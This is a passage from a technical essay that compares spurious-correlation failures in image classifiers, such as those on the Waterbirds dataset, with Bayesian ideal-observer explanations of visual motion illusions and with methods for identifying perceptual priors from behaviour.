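# Telling Rational Inductive Bias from Misgeneralization in Trained Models

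## Why a surprising generalization is hard to call an error

A machine-learning model generalizes when it gives answers for inputs that were absent from its training data. Sometimes those answers surprise the people who built it. For example, an image classifier may rely on the background instead of the object, or a game-playing agent may pursue an unintended target. Researchers usually count such cases as errors. But calling an answer an error assumes something about what the model should have concluded, and the training data may have supported the surprising conclusion as well as the intended one. Vision scientists faced the same difficulty with illusions, and they compare people with an ideal observer, a hypothetical perceiver that makes the best possible use of the available information. Researchers can make a similar comparison for trained models if they first state what information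 the model had and what counted as a good answer.

### The waterbird data set

A much-used test case comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new scenes, and called the result Waterbirds. The classifier has to tell water birds (seabirds such as albatrosses and puffins, and waterfowl such as mallards) from land birds, meaning all the other species. The scenes show either water, an ocean or a lake, or land, a bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background and 5% on the other one. *ExMap* (2024) gives the exact counts:

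| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Land birds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Water birds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that classified the bird by the background alone would be right on 4,555 of these 4,795 images, or 95%, and wrong on the other 240.

In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained on other photographs, and trained it on Waterbirds in the usual way, by minimizing the average loss over the training images. It learned to classify every training image correctly, including the mismatched ones. On new images, it scored 97.3% on average (weighting the four groups by their shares of the training set) but only 60.0% on its worst group, where random guessing would score 50%.

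Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that the network does learn what a water bird looks like. They trained networks on versions of the data with different shares of matched backgrounds. Accuracy on the worst group was 91.9% when half the backgrounds matched, 73.8% when 95% did, and 38.4% when all of them did. When the test backgrounds were replaced with plain gray, all three networks scored about 94% on the worst group, so they could tell the birds apart. The networks also used the background, and the score for a whole picture was close to the score for the bird plus the score for the background. On a mismatched picture, the bird and the background favor different classes, and too often the background outweighs the bird.

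Whether this is a failure of the algorithm, or a conclusion that the data supported, is harder to say than the 60% suggests.

### Terms for the question

The move from mostly matched backgrounds in training to evenly mixed ones in testing is a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model is trained on and those it receives later. Misgeneralization is behavior that fits the training data but departs from what the designers intended on new inputs, as when a classifier calls a mallard in a bamboo forest a land bird. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that this can happen when two settings of a network's parameters both do well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. Which setting training produces depends on the model's inductive biases and on chance, such as the random starting values. Because misgeneralization is defined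 by the designers' intention and not by the evidence available to the model, a model can misgeneralize without having drawn any wrong inference from its data.

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over others that fit its training data equally well. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, illustrate the need for one with a classifier of cats and dogs. Suppose the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training photograph but yellow in a new one. The network may have learned to tell cats from dogs whatever the pixel's color, or it may have learned a rule that swaps the two labels when the pixel is yellow. Both rules fit the training photographs perfectly, and a network can represent one nearly as easily as the other. Nobody seriously expects the swap, but nothing in the photographs rules it out, so that confidence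 comes from a belief about how networks learn.

Bayesian statistics represents such preferences with a prior, the probability that a learner gives each hypothesis before it sees the data. For the bird pictures, a learner might consider only two rules, that the label always follows the bird or that it follows the background 95% of the time. Its prior might be 20% for the bird rule and 80% for the background rule. The likelihood is the probability of the data if a given hypothesis were true. For a correctly labeled picture of a water bird in a forest, the likelihood of the label is 1 under the bird rule and 0.05 under the background rule. The posterior is the probability of each hypothesis after the learner sees the data, and it is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. That product is 0.2 × 1 for the bird rule and 0.8 × 0.05 for the background rule, so the bird rule's posterior is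 83%. A second such picture raises it to 99%, and the training set has 240 of them.

By this calculation the network inferred badly, but the calculation leaves out other rules, such as "go by the background, and memorize the exceptions." With the right list of exceptions, that rule fits all 4,795 images as perfectly as the bird rule does, so the two rules have equal likelihoods and differ only in their prior probabilities. Many sensible priors would give any one list of exceptions very little weight, but anyone who calls the network's inference bad on that basis has to defend the prior.

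A loss function sets the penalty for each kind of error. The background-only rule has a loss of 5% if every wrong answer counts equally and the loss is averaged over the training images, but 100% if the loss is the error rate in the worst of the four groups.

### Why every learner needs a bias

The No Free Lunch theorems show that data alone cannot determine how a learner should generalize, so a learner needs some inductive bias. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a version of this result that needs only counting.

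With n possible inputs and k possible labels, there are k^n functions that assign one label to each input. Once we observe the correct labels of m inputs, the labels of the other n − m remain free, so k^(n−m) functions fit the observations. Fixing the label of any one unseen input leaves k^(n−m−1) of these functions, whichever label we choose. The functions that fit the data therefore split evenly over all k labels at every unseen input.

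Their worked example has 19 inputs and 19 labels, both numbered from 0 to 18. The observations are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and the question is the value of f(0). Most people would answer 0, on the theory that f(x) = x. But 19^16 functions fit the three observations, about 288 quintillion, and for each of the 19 possible values of f(0) there are exactly 19^15 that produce it. One of the rivals is

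f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

with the result reduced to its remainder after division by 19. The product vanishes at 4, 8 and 11, so the function agrees with every observation, and it gives f(0) = 9.

Statistical learning theory shows that a learner choosing from a small class of functions is less likely to fit its data by accident, but it does not determine which small class to use. It therefore does not establish whether the rival is contrived, as one might object. The straight lines a₁x + a₀ form a small class, with 19² = 361 members, compared with 19⁴ = 130,321 cubics. But the rival also belongs to a class of 361, the functions x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. A learner restricted to that class would do well if the rival were the truth and badly if f(x) = x were, and the reverse holds for a learner restricted to straight lines.

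In Bayesian terms, a learner without bias starts from a uniform prior, which gives all k^n functions the same probability. After the three observations, its posterior is uniform over the functions consistent with them, and each value of f(0) still has probability 1/19. The learner has learned nothing about the sixteen inputs it didn't observe.

Experience can't supply the missing bias from scratch either. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same count to a series of learning problems. If every function was equally possible at the start, every function is still equally possible for the next problem, however many have been solved. They add a toy model of evolution in which the first creatures have every possible inborn function, and a creature survives only if it answers x to the input x. After three days of tests on 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors answer those inputs correctly, but only one in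 19 of them survives a new input on the fourth day. Selection helps only if the first population already contained more of some functions than of others.

The theorem gives every function equal weight, but nobody thinks the actual world was picked at random from all possible functions. Networks often generalize very well, so some biases evidently suit the world better than others. Ebtekar and colleagues favor a bias toward short programs. Still, for any new bird picture, half of all the labelings that agree with the Waterbirds training set classify it as a water bird, so the data can support a conclusion only in combination with some bias.

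### Three verdicts

A surprising generalization may mean that the model inferred correctly from the data it had, that it inferred badly, or that it inferred correctly under a prior or loss function its designers do not share. The first calls for better data, the second for a better algorithm, and the third for a better objective. Waterbirds provides some support for all three interpretations.

The case that the network inferred correctly is clearest when all the backgrounds match, because the bird and the scenery then predict the label equally well. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) examines similar situations, where a straight boundary through the unintended features separates the labels, and concludes that no algorithm can then tell those features from the intended ones. It would be unreasonable to criticize the network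 for its 38.4%. It needs mismatched pictures, and Kirichenko and colleagues' figures rise steeply as the share of them grows. Besides the mix of groups, the choice of examples also matters. In *Mind the Tail* (2026), which concerns the choice of small training subsets, changing the mix in a random selection raised accuracy on the worst group from 52.3% to 63.7%. With the mix held fixed, a selection of easy examples reached 64.0% and a selection of difficult ones reached 52.2%.

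*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports more than 90% accuracy on the worst group even when every training background matches the bird. This is consistent with the counting argument, although it looks like a counterexample. The method relies on an extra stage of pre-training that makes the network insensitive to backgrounds, so the preference for birds over scenery is in place before training on Waterbirds begins. The Waterbirds training set could not have supplied that preference.

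There is a good argument that the network inferred badly from the ordinary version of the data, which has 240 mismatched pictures. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, point out that using the background is sensible when the object is an unreliable guide to the label, because the background then adds information. They class Waterbirds with the tasks where the object is enough, and ask why networks still use the background. Part of their answer is gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce its loss. At the start the loss is about the same on every example, so the first steps push the weight on the background in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is the share of matched examples. This quantity is zero when p is 50% and 0.9 when p is 95%. Later steps could undo the push, but they shrink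 as the loss falls, and the correction takes exponentially long. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a related result, that in a simplified model of network training, the network initially learns an unintended feature faster than the intended one when the unintended feature is common and strong.

Nagarajan and colleagues isolated the effect in an experiment on handwritten digits and small photographs. They made two versions of every image, one with an added mark that agreed with its label and one with a mark that disagreed, so the mark did not help predict the label. Then they duplicated the agreeing versions until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the mark. But a duplicate adds no new image or label, so if labels are free of noise, it rules out only hypotheses that the original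 already ruled out. A learner that reasoned correctly would therefore not have relied more on the mark after the duplicates were added.

Waterbirds may not belong with these clean cases. *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) reports that some of its land birds are labeled "water bird" and that some backgrounds already contained birds. Since the label determined the background, most of the mislabeled land birds will have ended up on water. In those pictures the background predicts the label and the bird does not, so a learner had some good reason to use the background. After corrections, ordinary training reached 80.8% accuracy on the worst group, compared with the published 60.0%. The errors may not account for the whole difference, because Kirichenko and colleagues got 73.8% with data built by the original procedure.

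The third verdict fits another experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, in which a strong penalty on large weights kept the network from fitting every training image. Under the ordinary average loss, it got 97.6% of the training images right overall but only 35.7% in its worst group, and 21.3% in the worst group at test. This was a reasonable result given that loss, because the mismatched groups are so small that errors there barely affect the average. When they trained the network to minimize the loss of the worst group instead, with the same penalty, the worst group reached 97.5% in training and 84.6% at test. With both methods tuned, switching to the worst-group loss raised accuracy in the worst group from 63.7% to 91.4% and lowered average accuracy from 97.0% to 93.5%. Someone who expects the training proportions to persist might reasonably keep the network trained on the average loss.

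Even here the objective explains only part of the improvement. A network that fits every training image perfectly has already minimized both losses, so the choice between them matters much less. Without the strong penalty, the new objective raised accuracy on the worst group only to 76.9%. According to *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), training for the worst group helps largely by changing how the network's last layer weights its features, which are about as good after ordinary training. Kirichenko and colleagues matched or beat the best methods of the time by retraining only that layer on a small set of pictures with balanced backgrounds.

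A successful fix therefore does not show what caused the problem. Better data, different training and a different objective each improve the score on Waterbirds. In the experiment with duplicated images, deleting the duplicates would remove the extra reliance on the mark, even though the algorithm was at fault. To decide whether a generalization is an error, one has to work out what correct inference would have concluded from the same training data, under a stated prior and loss, and compare the model's answers with that conclusion.

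## How vision science shows an illusion to be optimal inference

Vision scientists calculate the answer an ideal observer would reach by correct inference. In some cases it is the same wrong answer that people give. In the best-known example, people tend to see faint moving patterns as moving too slowly and sometimes in the wrong direction.

### From Helmholtz to signal detection

The idea that seeing involves inference goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz, a German physicist and physiologist who proposed in the mid-19th century that people supplement the poor images in their eyes with "unconscious inferences" based on experience. *Perception and Reality* explains that he called them unconscious because observers are rarely aware that experience affects what they see. The images need supplementing because different objects can produce the same one. For example, the outlines on the retina of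 an ellipse facing the viewer and a circle tilted away can be identical (Geisler and Kersten, 2002, *Illusions, perception and Bayes*). A viewer can choose between them only by knowing which shapes and tilts are common.

The mathematics came later, from work on detecting weak signals. According to *Sequential Ideal-Observer Analysis of Visual Discriminations* (Geisler, 1989), the physicists Hessel de Vries and Albert Rose first applied the ideal observer to vision in the early 1940s. Even a steady lamp delivers a slightly different number of photons from one moment to the next, so a perfect detector would still miss some faint spots of light. De Vries and Rose calculated that the intensity of the faintest spot such a detector could find rises with the square root of the background's intensity. Human thresholds follow this law only over a limited range.

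In the 1950s, researchers developed calculations of this kind into a general theory of signal detection. Kersten and Mamassian (2009), in *Ideal Observer Theory*, explain it with an observer who has to guess from one noisy light reading whether a lamp is set to low or high. Suppose the readings average 10 on low and 12 on high, with a standard deviation of 1. If the settings are equally common, the observer makes the fewest errors by answering "high" whenever the reading exceeds 11. If high is three times as common as low, the best cutoff drops to about 10.45. The observer now mistakes low for high 33% of the time instead of 16%, but the overall error rate falls from 16% to 13%. Someone who tested this observer only with the lamp on low would conclude that its judgment had worsened.

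### The procedure

An ideal-observer calculation begins with the task. *Characterizing the Effects of Stimulus and Neural Variability on Perceptual Performance* (Geisler, Burge and colleagues, 2014) describes this step as listing the possible states of the world, the possible responses and the goal. A simple task is to estimate, from a single measurement, the speed of an object that moves left or right along a line. Positive speeds are to the right and negative speeds are to the left.

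To model the measurement noise, suppose each measurement m equals the true speed v plus a random error drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centered on zero. The noisier the measurements, the larger the distribution's standard deviation s, or width. The likelihood of a true speed v is then proportional to exp(−(m − v)²/2s²), which is highest at v = m and falls off more slowly when s is large.

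The observer also needs a prior and a loss function. In this example, the prior is a Gaussian centered on zero with a width of 5 degrees of visual angle per second, so slow objects are more common than fast ones. The loss is the squared error. Simoncelli (2009), in *Optimal Estimation in Sensory Systems*, explains that the best estimate under this loss is the mean of the posterior. If the loss is instead the same for every error, however small, the best estimate is the posterior's peak. The mean and peak of a Gaussian posterior are the same, but Geisler and Kersten point out that the choice of loss function can matter for other shapes. If the posterior has a tall, narrow peak and a lower, broader one, an observer who can tolerate small errors may do better to choose the broader peak.

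Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the posterior, and its peak is the estimate. When the prior and likelihood are Gaussian, the estimate is an average in which each piece of information is weighted by the inverse of its variance, the square of its width. Weiss and Adelson (1998), in *Slow and Smooth*, illustrate this with a woman who wants to know the temperature outside. One messenger confidently reports 80 degrees, another hesitantly reports 60, and she knows that 90 is typical for the time of year. If the widths are 5 degrees for the first messenger and 10 for both the second messenger and the seasonal prior, the weights are 4, 1 and 1, and her best estimate is about 78. She would do worse if she trusted the messengers equally or ignored the season.

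In the speed example the prior is centered on zero, so the weighted average reduces to

estimate = m × 5²/(5² + s²).

For a measured speed of 10 and noise of 2.5, the estimate is 10 × 25/31.25, or 8. If the noise is 5, the same measurement gives 10 × 25/50, or 5. The estimate moves closer to the prior's center as the measurement becomes less reliable.

The last step is to compare these estimates with what people report. Experimenters usually show people a test stimulus and a standard and ask which is faster, rather than asking for a number. They then look for the test speed at which people choose each equally often.

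### Why a biased estimate can be the better one

An ideal observer may halve every measurement because doing so can reduce its mean squared error. When the noise and the prior both have a width of 5, an observer who reports the raw measurement has a mean squared error of 5², or 25. An observer who halves it reports (v + noise)/2, where v is the true speed, so the error is (noise − v)/2. Because the noise and the speed are independent and each has a variance of 25, the mean squared error is (25 + 25)/4, or 12.5, which is half that of the raw measurement. The gain is smaller when measurements are more reliable. At a noise level of 2.5, the best estimate has a mean squared error of 5, compared with 6.25 for the raw measurement.

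These figures are averages over all the speeds in the assumed world. With the noise at 5, individual speeds fare very differently:

| True speed | Average estimate | Mean squared error, halved measurement | Mean squared error, raw measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.25 | 25 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 10 | 5 | 31.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 7.5 | 62.5 | 25 |

Halving does worse for objects that move faster than about 8.7 in either direction, but only 8% of objects in this world move that fast. An experimenter could easily choose one of them. If the experimenter repeatedly shows an object moving at 10, the ideal observer's estimates will average 5, and the experimenter will record a strong illusion.

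"Optimal" therefore means that no other way of using the measurements has a lower average loss over the assumed world. An optimal observer can still be wrong about any particular stimulus, even consistently so when an experimenter shows it repeatedly. Simoncelli notes that an optimal estimator need not be unbiased, that is, correct on average for each true value, though many authors mistakenly expect it to be. He also warns that a claim of optimality relies on hidden assumptions unless it specifies the prior, the noise, the loss function and the range of estimators considered.

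### The aperture problem

Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, applied this reasoning to motion in two dimensions, which is ambiguous even without noise. (Weiss later made a similar comparison for image classifiers.) When a long, straight edge moves behind a small hole, a viewer can detect only motion perpendicular to the edge, because sliding the edge along its own length changes nothing in view. Many velocities are therefore consistent with what the viewer sees, and they form a straight line on a graph of possible velocities. Vision scientists call this ambiguity the aperture problem. It affects all motion perception, since the early stages of vision respond to small patches of the image.

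Two edges with different orientations can resolve the ambiguity. Researchers often study this with plaids, which consist of two sets of stripes laid over each other. Each set is consistent with a line of possible velocities, and the true velocity lies where the two lines cross. But people sometimes see the plaid move in roughly the direction of the vector average, which is the average of the velocities perpendicular to each set of stripes. The same happens with a thin, low-contrast rhombus, which seems to move diagonally when it is actually moving horizontally. At high contrast, people see the thin rhombus move horizontally, and they see a fat rhombus move horizontally at either contrast.

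Weiss and colleagues looked for a single calculation, starting from the image itself, that would explain this. They objected to supposing that the visual system applies one rule to some shapes and contrasts and a second rule to others, because a sufficiently complicated combination of rules can fit any experiment.

Let X and Y be the rates at which brightness changes across the image at some point, horizontally and vertically, and let T be the rate at which it changes there over time. If the pattern moves with velocity (vx, vy) and its brightness does not otherwise change, then

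X·vx + Y·vy + T = 0.

This is one equation with two unknowns, which is the aperture problem in another form. Weiss and colleagues added Gaussian noise of width σ, so a velocity no longer has to satisfy the equation exactly. Its likelihood is proportional to

exp(−(X·vx + Y·vy + T)²/2σ²),

summed in the exponent over a small patch of the image. On the graph of possible velocities, an edge gives a blurred line of high likelihood, and a corner gives a compact spot near the true velocity. Lowering the contrast shrinks X, Y and T but leaves σ the same, so the likelihood becomes wider. At zero contrast, all velocities are equally likely.

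The prior was a Gaussian centered on zero speed, proportional to exp(−(vx² + vy²)/2σₚ²), so it favored slow motion. The psychologist Hans Wallach had already suggested in 1935 that people see a single line move perpendicular to itself because that is the slowest motion consistent with the image.

If the noise is independent from place to place and the whole pattern moves together, the posterior is the product of the prior and all the likelihoods. It is Gaussian as well, so its mean and its peak are the same. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives the estimated velocity:

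v* = −(A + r²E)⁻¹ b.

Here A is a two-by-two matrix with ΣX² and ΣY² on its diagonal and ΣXY off it, b is the column (ΣXT, ΣYT), and E is the identity matrix. The sums run over the whole image. The only free parameter is r = σ/σₚ, the ratio of the noise to the width of the prior. Multiplying σ and σₚ by the same number changes the observer's certainty but not the estimate.

This equation gives both of the older rules for plaids at extreme values of r. When r is close to zero, the prior has almost no effect, and the estimate is the velocity where the lines cross. When r is very large, the matrix A hardly matters, and the estimate is close to −b/r². For two equally strong sets of stripes, this estimate is a very slow motion in the direction of the vector average.

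The equation also explains why the shape of the rhombus matters. Suppose a pattern has two equally strong sets of edges, ignoring any corners, whose perpendiculars point 40° and 60° to one side of the true direction of motion. If the noise in each set's perpendicular velocity is one tenth as wide as the prior, the estimated direction is off by 4°. If the noise is half as wide as the prior, the estimate is off by 35°, compared with 48° for the vector average. But if the two sets of edges are at right angles to each other, the estimated direction is correct at any noise level and only the speed is too low. Edges with similar orientations provide little information about motion along their length, so the prior has more influence on that part of the estimate.

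The result depends on the form of the noise as well as its amount. In a simplified version of the model, Weiss and Adelson considered likelihoods that are nonzero only at a fixed distance from each line. The best estimate was then the perpendicular velocity of the slower set of stripes, which is neither the crossing point nor the vector average.

### Comparing the model with people

Weiss and colleagues showed three people a series of low-contrast rhombuses that ranged from thin to fat. Each person saw 100 presentations and indicated the direction of motion with a computer mouse. The perceived direction moved gradually from diagonal to nearly horizontal as the rhombus became fatter, and the equation fitted this curve closely. They had adjusted r by hand to get the fit, but the general pattern remained when they made r ten times larger or smaller. No value of r can make the model more accurate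 about thin rhombuses than fat ones, or at low contrast than at high contrast, so the model would have failed if people had shown either pattern.

They took their other data from published experiments. In *Effect of Contrast on Human Speed Perception*, Stone and Thompson (1992) showed people two gratings, or patterns of stripes, drifting upward at the same time and asked which was faster. Five of their six observers consistently saw the lower-contrast grating as slower. On average, a grating with 70% contrast had to move 35% slower to appear as fast as one with 10% contrast moving at 2 degrees per second.

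For a single grating with vertical stripes, the equation simplifies to

estimated speed = true speed × ΣX²/(ΣX² + r²).

Halving the contrast divides ΣX² by four, so an estimate that was 80% of the true speed falls to 50%, as in the example with measurements of 10 and estimates of 8 and 5. The model reproduces the illusion but mispredicts how the effect depends on contrast. With r set so that the estimate is 50% of the true speed at 10% contrast, it is 80% at 20% contrast, 94% at 40% and 98% at 80%. Halving the contrast should therefore reduce the estimate much more for faint gratings than for strong ones. In Stone and Thompson's data, the effect depended mainly on the ratio of the two contrasts, at least when both were 10% or higher.

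Weiss and colleagues got a better fit by first converting the actual contrast into a perceived contrast with a nonlinear function. Another group had measured such a function for each observer in a separate experiment, in which people compared contrasts instead of speeds. With the measured functions, the model's predictions generally agreed with the speeds people reported, which suggests that the better fit was not mere curve-fitting.

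In a type I plaid, the true direction of motion lies between the perpendiculars to the two sets of stripes, and the vector average is fairly close to it. In a type II plaid, the true direction lies outside the perpendiculars, and the vector average can be far from it. Weiss and colleagues compared the model with one observer's reports of both types, in five conditions where the stripes differed in orientation by 22.3°. At low contrast, the observer saw type I plaids move in nearly the true direction and type II plaids move about 55° away from it. The model reproduced this difference. The experimenters who collected these data had explained them with two kinds of motion analyzer whose combination changed with contrast.

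The model also accounted for other experiments with type II plaids, in which people's reports shifted gradually from the vector average toward the true direction as the orientations of the two sets of stripes moved apart. When the two sets differ in contrast, people see the plaid move in a direction too close to the perpendicular of the higher-contrast stripes, by up to 20° in an experiment that Stone and Thompson describe. In the model, this happens because the fainter stripes have a wider likelihood and so influence the estimate less.

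In another experiment, people watched an array of short, slanted lines that moved upward, although the motion perpendicular to the lines was downward. At low contrast, people judged the direction wrong much more often than they would have by guessing. The visible line ends showed the true direction, and the original explanation involved separate mechanisms for ends and lines. The model explains the errors with a single mechanism, because at low contrast even the ends give weak evidence and the slower, downward motion has the higher prior probability. However, Weiss and colleagues had to add random noise to the model's decisions, and choose the amount by hand, to turn its estimates into percentages of correct answers.

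### What the agreement supports

Geisler distinguishes an ideal observer, which describes the physical limits on performance, from a model of human performance. Unless the physics or the calculation is wrong, a poor match with people does not refute the ideal observer. It shows that people lose information after the stage that the calculation covers. A close match suggests that later stages lose little information.

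Geisler and colleagues give an example of each. In one task, people judge whether two short line segments on either side of an object belong to the same contour. An ideal observer based on measurements of natural photographs is right 87% of the time, and people are right 83% of the time. In the other task, people estimate the brightness of a missing pixel. The ideal observer is typically off by about 9 gray levels out of 256, and people are off by about 16. But the retina mostly transmits contrast, and an ideal observer given only contrast does about as well as people. The gap is therefore probably due to information lost in the retina rather than poor inference.

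Kersten and Mamassian distinguish using an ideal observer as a benchmark, in a task where the experimenter controls the probabilities, from using it as an approximate theory of what people do. Weiss and colleagues used their motion model in the second way. They assumed the prior and the noise, and set r by hand for each experiment, although they kept it constant across the conditions within each one. They justified this by saying that different people probably make different assumptions about noise. Still, the human data helped determine the standard against which they compared people. If the evidence for a slow-speed prior is that it predicts the illusions, the same illusions cannot independently show that people perceive motion optimally.

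The argument is still somewhat convincing, because one equation with one parameter reproduces many effects that had seemed unrelated, and several of its predictions hold for any value of the parameter. Weiss and colleagues also proposed a stricter test. If r is a fixed property of each observer, people who greatly underestimate the speed of faint gratings should also make larger errors when judging the direction of type II plaids.

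The assumption that low contrast makes measurements noisier is open to question. If it were true, low contrast should also make small differences in speed harder to detect, but Stone and Thompson found no systematic relation between the contrast ratio and the precision of their observers' judgments. Yu, Kemp and Domini (2026), in *Does contrast modulate estimation noise in visual speed perception?*, looked at precision directly and concluded that low contrast may reduce perceived speed without adding noise.

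An early experiment found the opposite illusion, in which fast gratings look faster at low contrast. A prior centered on zero speed cannot produce this effect. Weiss and colleagues set the result aside because the experiment's author had failed to reproduce it, but *Speed can go up as well as down at low contrast* (Thompson, Brooks and Hammet, 2005) later confirmed it.

Weiss and colleagues acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for the prior, and Geisler and Kersten called its exact form an educated guess. Both groups recommended addressing this by measuring how fast things move in natural scenes.

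## Checking the prior: measured, fitted and mistaken priors

An ideal-observer calculation depends on its prior, and researchers who choose the prior after seeing how people respond can often make the responses look optimal. The 2002 motion model is open to this objection because the main evidence for its slow-speed prior was that it explained the illusions. Since then, researchers have inferred priors from more detailed behavioral data, measured them in natural scenes, and trained artificial networks while controlling everything the networks see.

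### Different observers with the same responses

In the earlier speed example, an observer with a prior centered on zero and a squared-error loss reports half of every measurement m when the noise and the prior are both 5 degrees per second wide.

A second observer has the same noise but expects objects to move to the right, with a prior centered on 5. The posterior has a mean of m/2 + 2.5 and a width of about 3.5. This observer's loss is proportional to the size of the error, but is about 3.2 times as large for an error to the right as for an equal error to the left. The best estimate is the point with 24% of the posterior to its left, which is 2.5 below the mean, so the second observer also reports m/2.

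The two observers have different beliefs about how objects move and about which errors matter, but they respond identically to every measurement, so more trials of the same kind would not help an experimenter tell them apart. Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, encountered this problem when responses fell short of the correct value, which either the prior or the weight given to different errors could explain. Their estimates of the two were strongly correlated, so a change in one could offset a change in the other.

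Different combinations of prior and noise can also produce the same average report. An observer whose noise and prior are both 2.5 wide halves every measurement, just as the first observer does. Their average reports for any given speed are therefore the same, but the second observer's reports have a standard deviation of 1.25 instead of 2.5. An experimenter who records the scatter can distinguish the two.

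Changing the noise can distinguish even the two observers that gave identical responses. If the noise falls to 2.5, the observer with the prior centered on zero reports 0.8m for a measurement m, and the one who expects rightward motion reports 0.8m − 0.58. For a measurement of 10, they report 8 and 7.4.

### When behavior identifies the prior

Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, warned that many combinations of prior, likelihood and loss give results that no experimenter could tell apart. Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, proved when this happens for a broad class of models.

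In these models, a smooth function converts a stimulus, such as the orientation of a bar, into an internal signal with Gaussian noise. Where the function is steeper, the observer can distinguish similar stimuli more easily. Fisher information, J, measures this precision and is inversely proportional to the square of the smallest difference the observer can reliably detect. The loss is the size of the error raised to a power p, so p = 2 gives the squared error.

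When the noise is small, an experimenter can always recover J from how much the responses to neighboring stimuli overlap. If the loss is known, the biases in the responses then reveal the prior. If the loss is unknown and all the trials have the same noise, an observer with power p responds just like an observer with power q and a different prior:

new prior ∝ old prior × J^((q − p)/4).

An observer who reports the posterior's peak corresponds to a power of −1 in this formula. Suppose people can detect differences half as large around horizontal as around diagonal, which makes J four times as high at horizontal. Suppose also that the true observer has a uniform prior and minimizes the squared error. The prior that an experimenter infers then depends on the loss that the experimenter assumes:

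| Assumed loss | Inferred probability of horizontal, relative to diagonal |
|---|---|
| Posterior's peak | 0.35 |
| Absolute error (power 1) | 0.71 |
| Squared error (power 2) | 1 |
| Power 4 | 2 |
| Power 8 | 8 |

All five models fit equally well. One experimenter could conclude that the observer expects diagonal bars, and another that the observer expects horizontal ones.

Hahn and colleagues proved that two low levels of noise are enough to identify the prior, the precision and the loss in almost all of these models. An experimenter can change the noise, for example by showing the stimulus for longer, and does not need to know how large the noise is. In their simulations, 40,000 trials at one noise level sometimes failed to identify the loss. Using four noise levels instead of one could help more than doubling the number of trials would.

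The exceptions include a model that researchers often use for quantities such as duration, in which the smallest detectable difference grows in proportion to the quantity (Weber's law) and the logarithm of the quantity has a Gaussian prior. Speed provides a related example. Suppose the noise has a width of s on a natural-log scale and the prior is proportional to 1/vⁿ, where v is speed. For a measured speed m, the posterior has its peak at m × exp(−ns²) and its mean at m × exp((1.5 − n)s²). An observer who reports the peak with n = 1 therefore gives the same answer, m × exp(−s²), as one who reports the mean with n = 2.5, for any s.

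People's speed discrimination roughly follows Weber's law, so this ambiguity affects the slow-speed prior. The inferred exponent depends on the assumed loss, although both exponents in the example favor slow speeds. Hahn and colleagues suggest resolving the ambiguity by having people adapt to an unusual mix of stimuli, which should change their prior. In a simulation with a two-peaked prior, this made the loss identifiable.

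Hahn and colleagues' theorems do not cover losses that penalize errors in one direction more heavily than the other, and they assume that the responses come from a Bayesian observer. So even if only one prior fits the data, this does not show that people perceive optimally. Hahn and colleagues recommend simulating responses from the fitted model and checking that they have the same biases and variability as the real responses.

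### Inferring a speed prior from behavior

Stocker and Simoncelli (2005), in *Constraining a Bayesian Model of Human Visual Speed Perception*, showed people two drifting gratings and asked which was faster. They recorded the speeds at which gratings of different contrast looked equally fast, and also the smallest differences in speed that people could reliably detect. These thresholds give an estimate of the noise. On a logarithmic scale of speed, the illusion then reveals the slope of the prior, because

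shift in perceived speed = slope of the log prior × noise variance.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 at high contrast and 0.4 at low contrast, so the variances differ by 0.12. If the low-contrast grating looks about 5% slower than the high-contrast one, the log prior has a slope of about −0.4 in log speed. On the ordinary speed scale, the prior is proportional to 1/v^1.4.

The actual data from two people gave exponents of 1.41 and 1.35. A prior of this form gives fast motion a much higher probability than the Gaussian that Weiss and colleagues had assumed for convenience. Their model therefore correctly included a preference for slow speeds but gave it the wrong form. However, Stocker and Simoncelli measured thresholds at only two contrasts. At the others, they had to infer the noise from the same speed matches they used to infer the prior.

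In later studies of this kind, the inferred priors differed greatly from person to person, which may mean that the models were too flexible. *Prior Expectations in Visual Speed Perception Predict Encoding Characteristics of Neurons* (Zhang and Stocker, 2022) constrains the model with the efficient coding hypothesis, which holds that the nervous system represents common values more precisely than rare ones. In this model, precision at each speed is proportional to the prior probability of that speed, so once the prior is fixed, only the overall amount of noise at each contrast remains to be fitted.

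Zhang and Stocker refitted data from four people, each tested in 72 combinations of speed and contrast. The exponents now ranged only from 0.79 to 1.10, and the fit was as good as that of the earlier, more flexible model. They then examined recordings from 480 neurons in a motion-sensitive area of the macaque brain. The precision with which these neurons represented speed also fell roughly as 1/v. When they replaced each person's fitted prior with the one derived from the neurons, the model predicted that person's choices about as well.

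This is better evidence than the fit alone, since the fit to the human data did not use the neural data. But it relies on the assumed link between precision and probability, and on the assumption that people report the posterior's peak. Zhang and Stocker acknowledge that a different coding rule and loss function might support another exponent, though they think this unlikely.

### Measuring the prior in the environment

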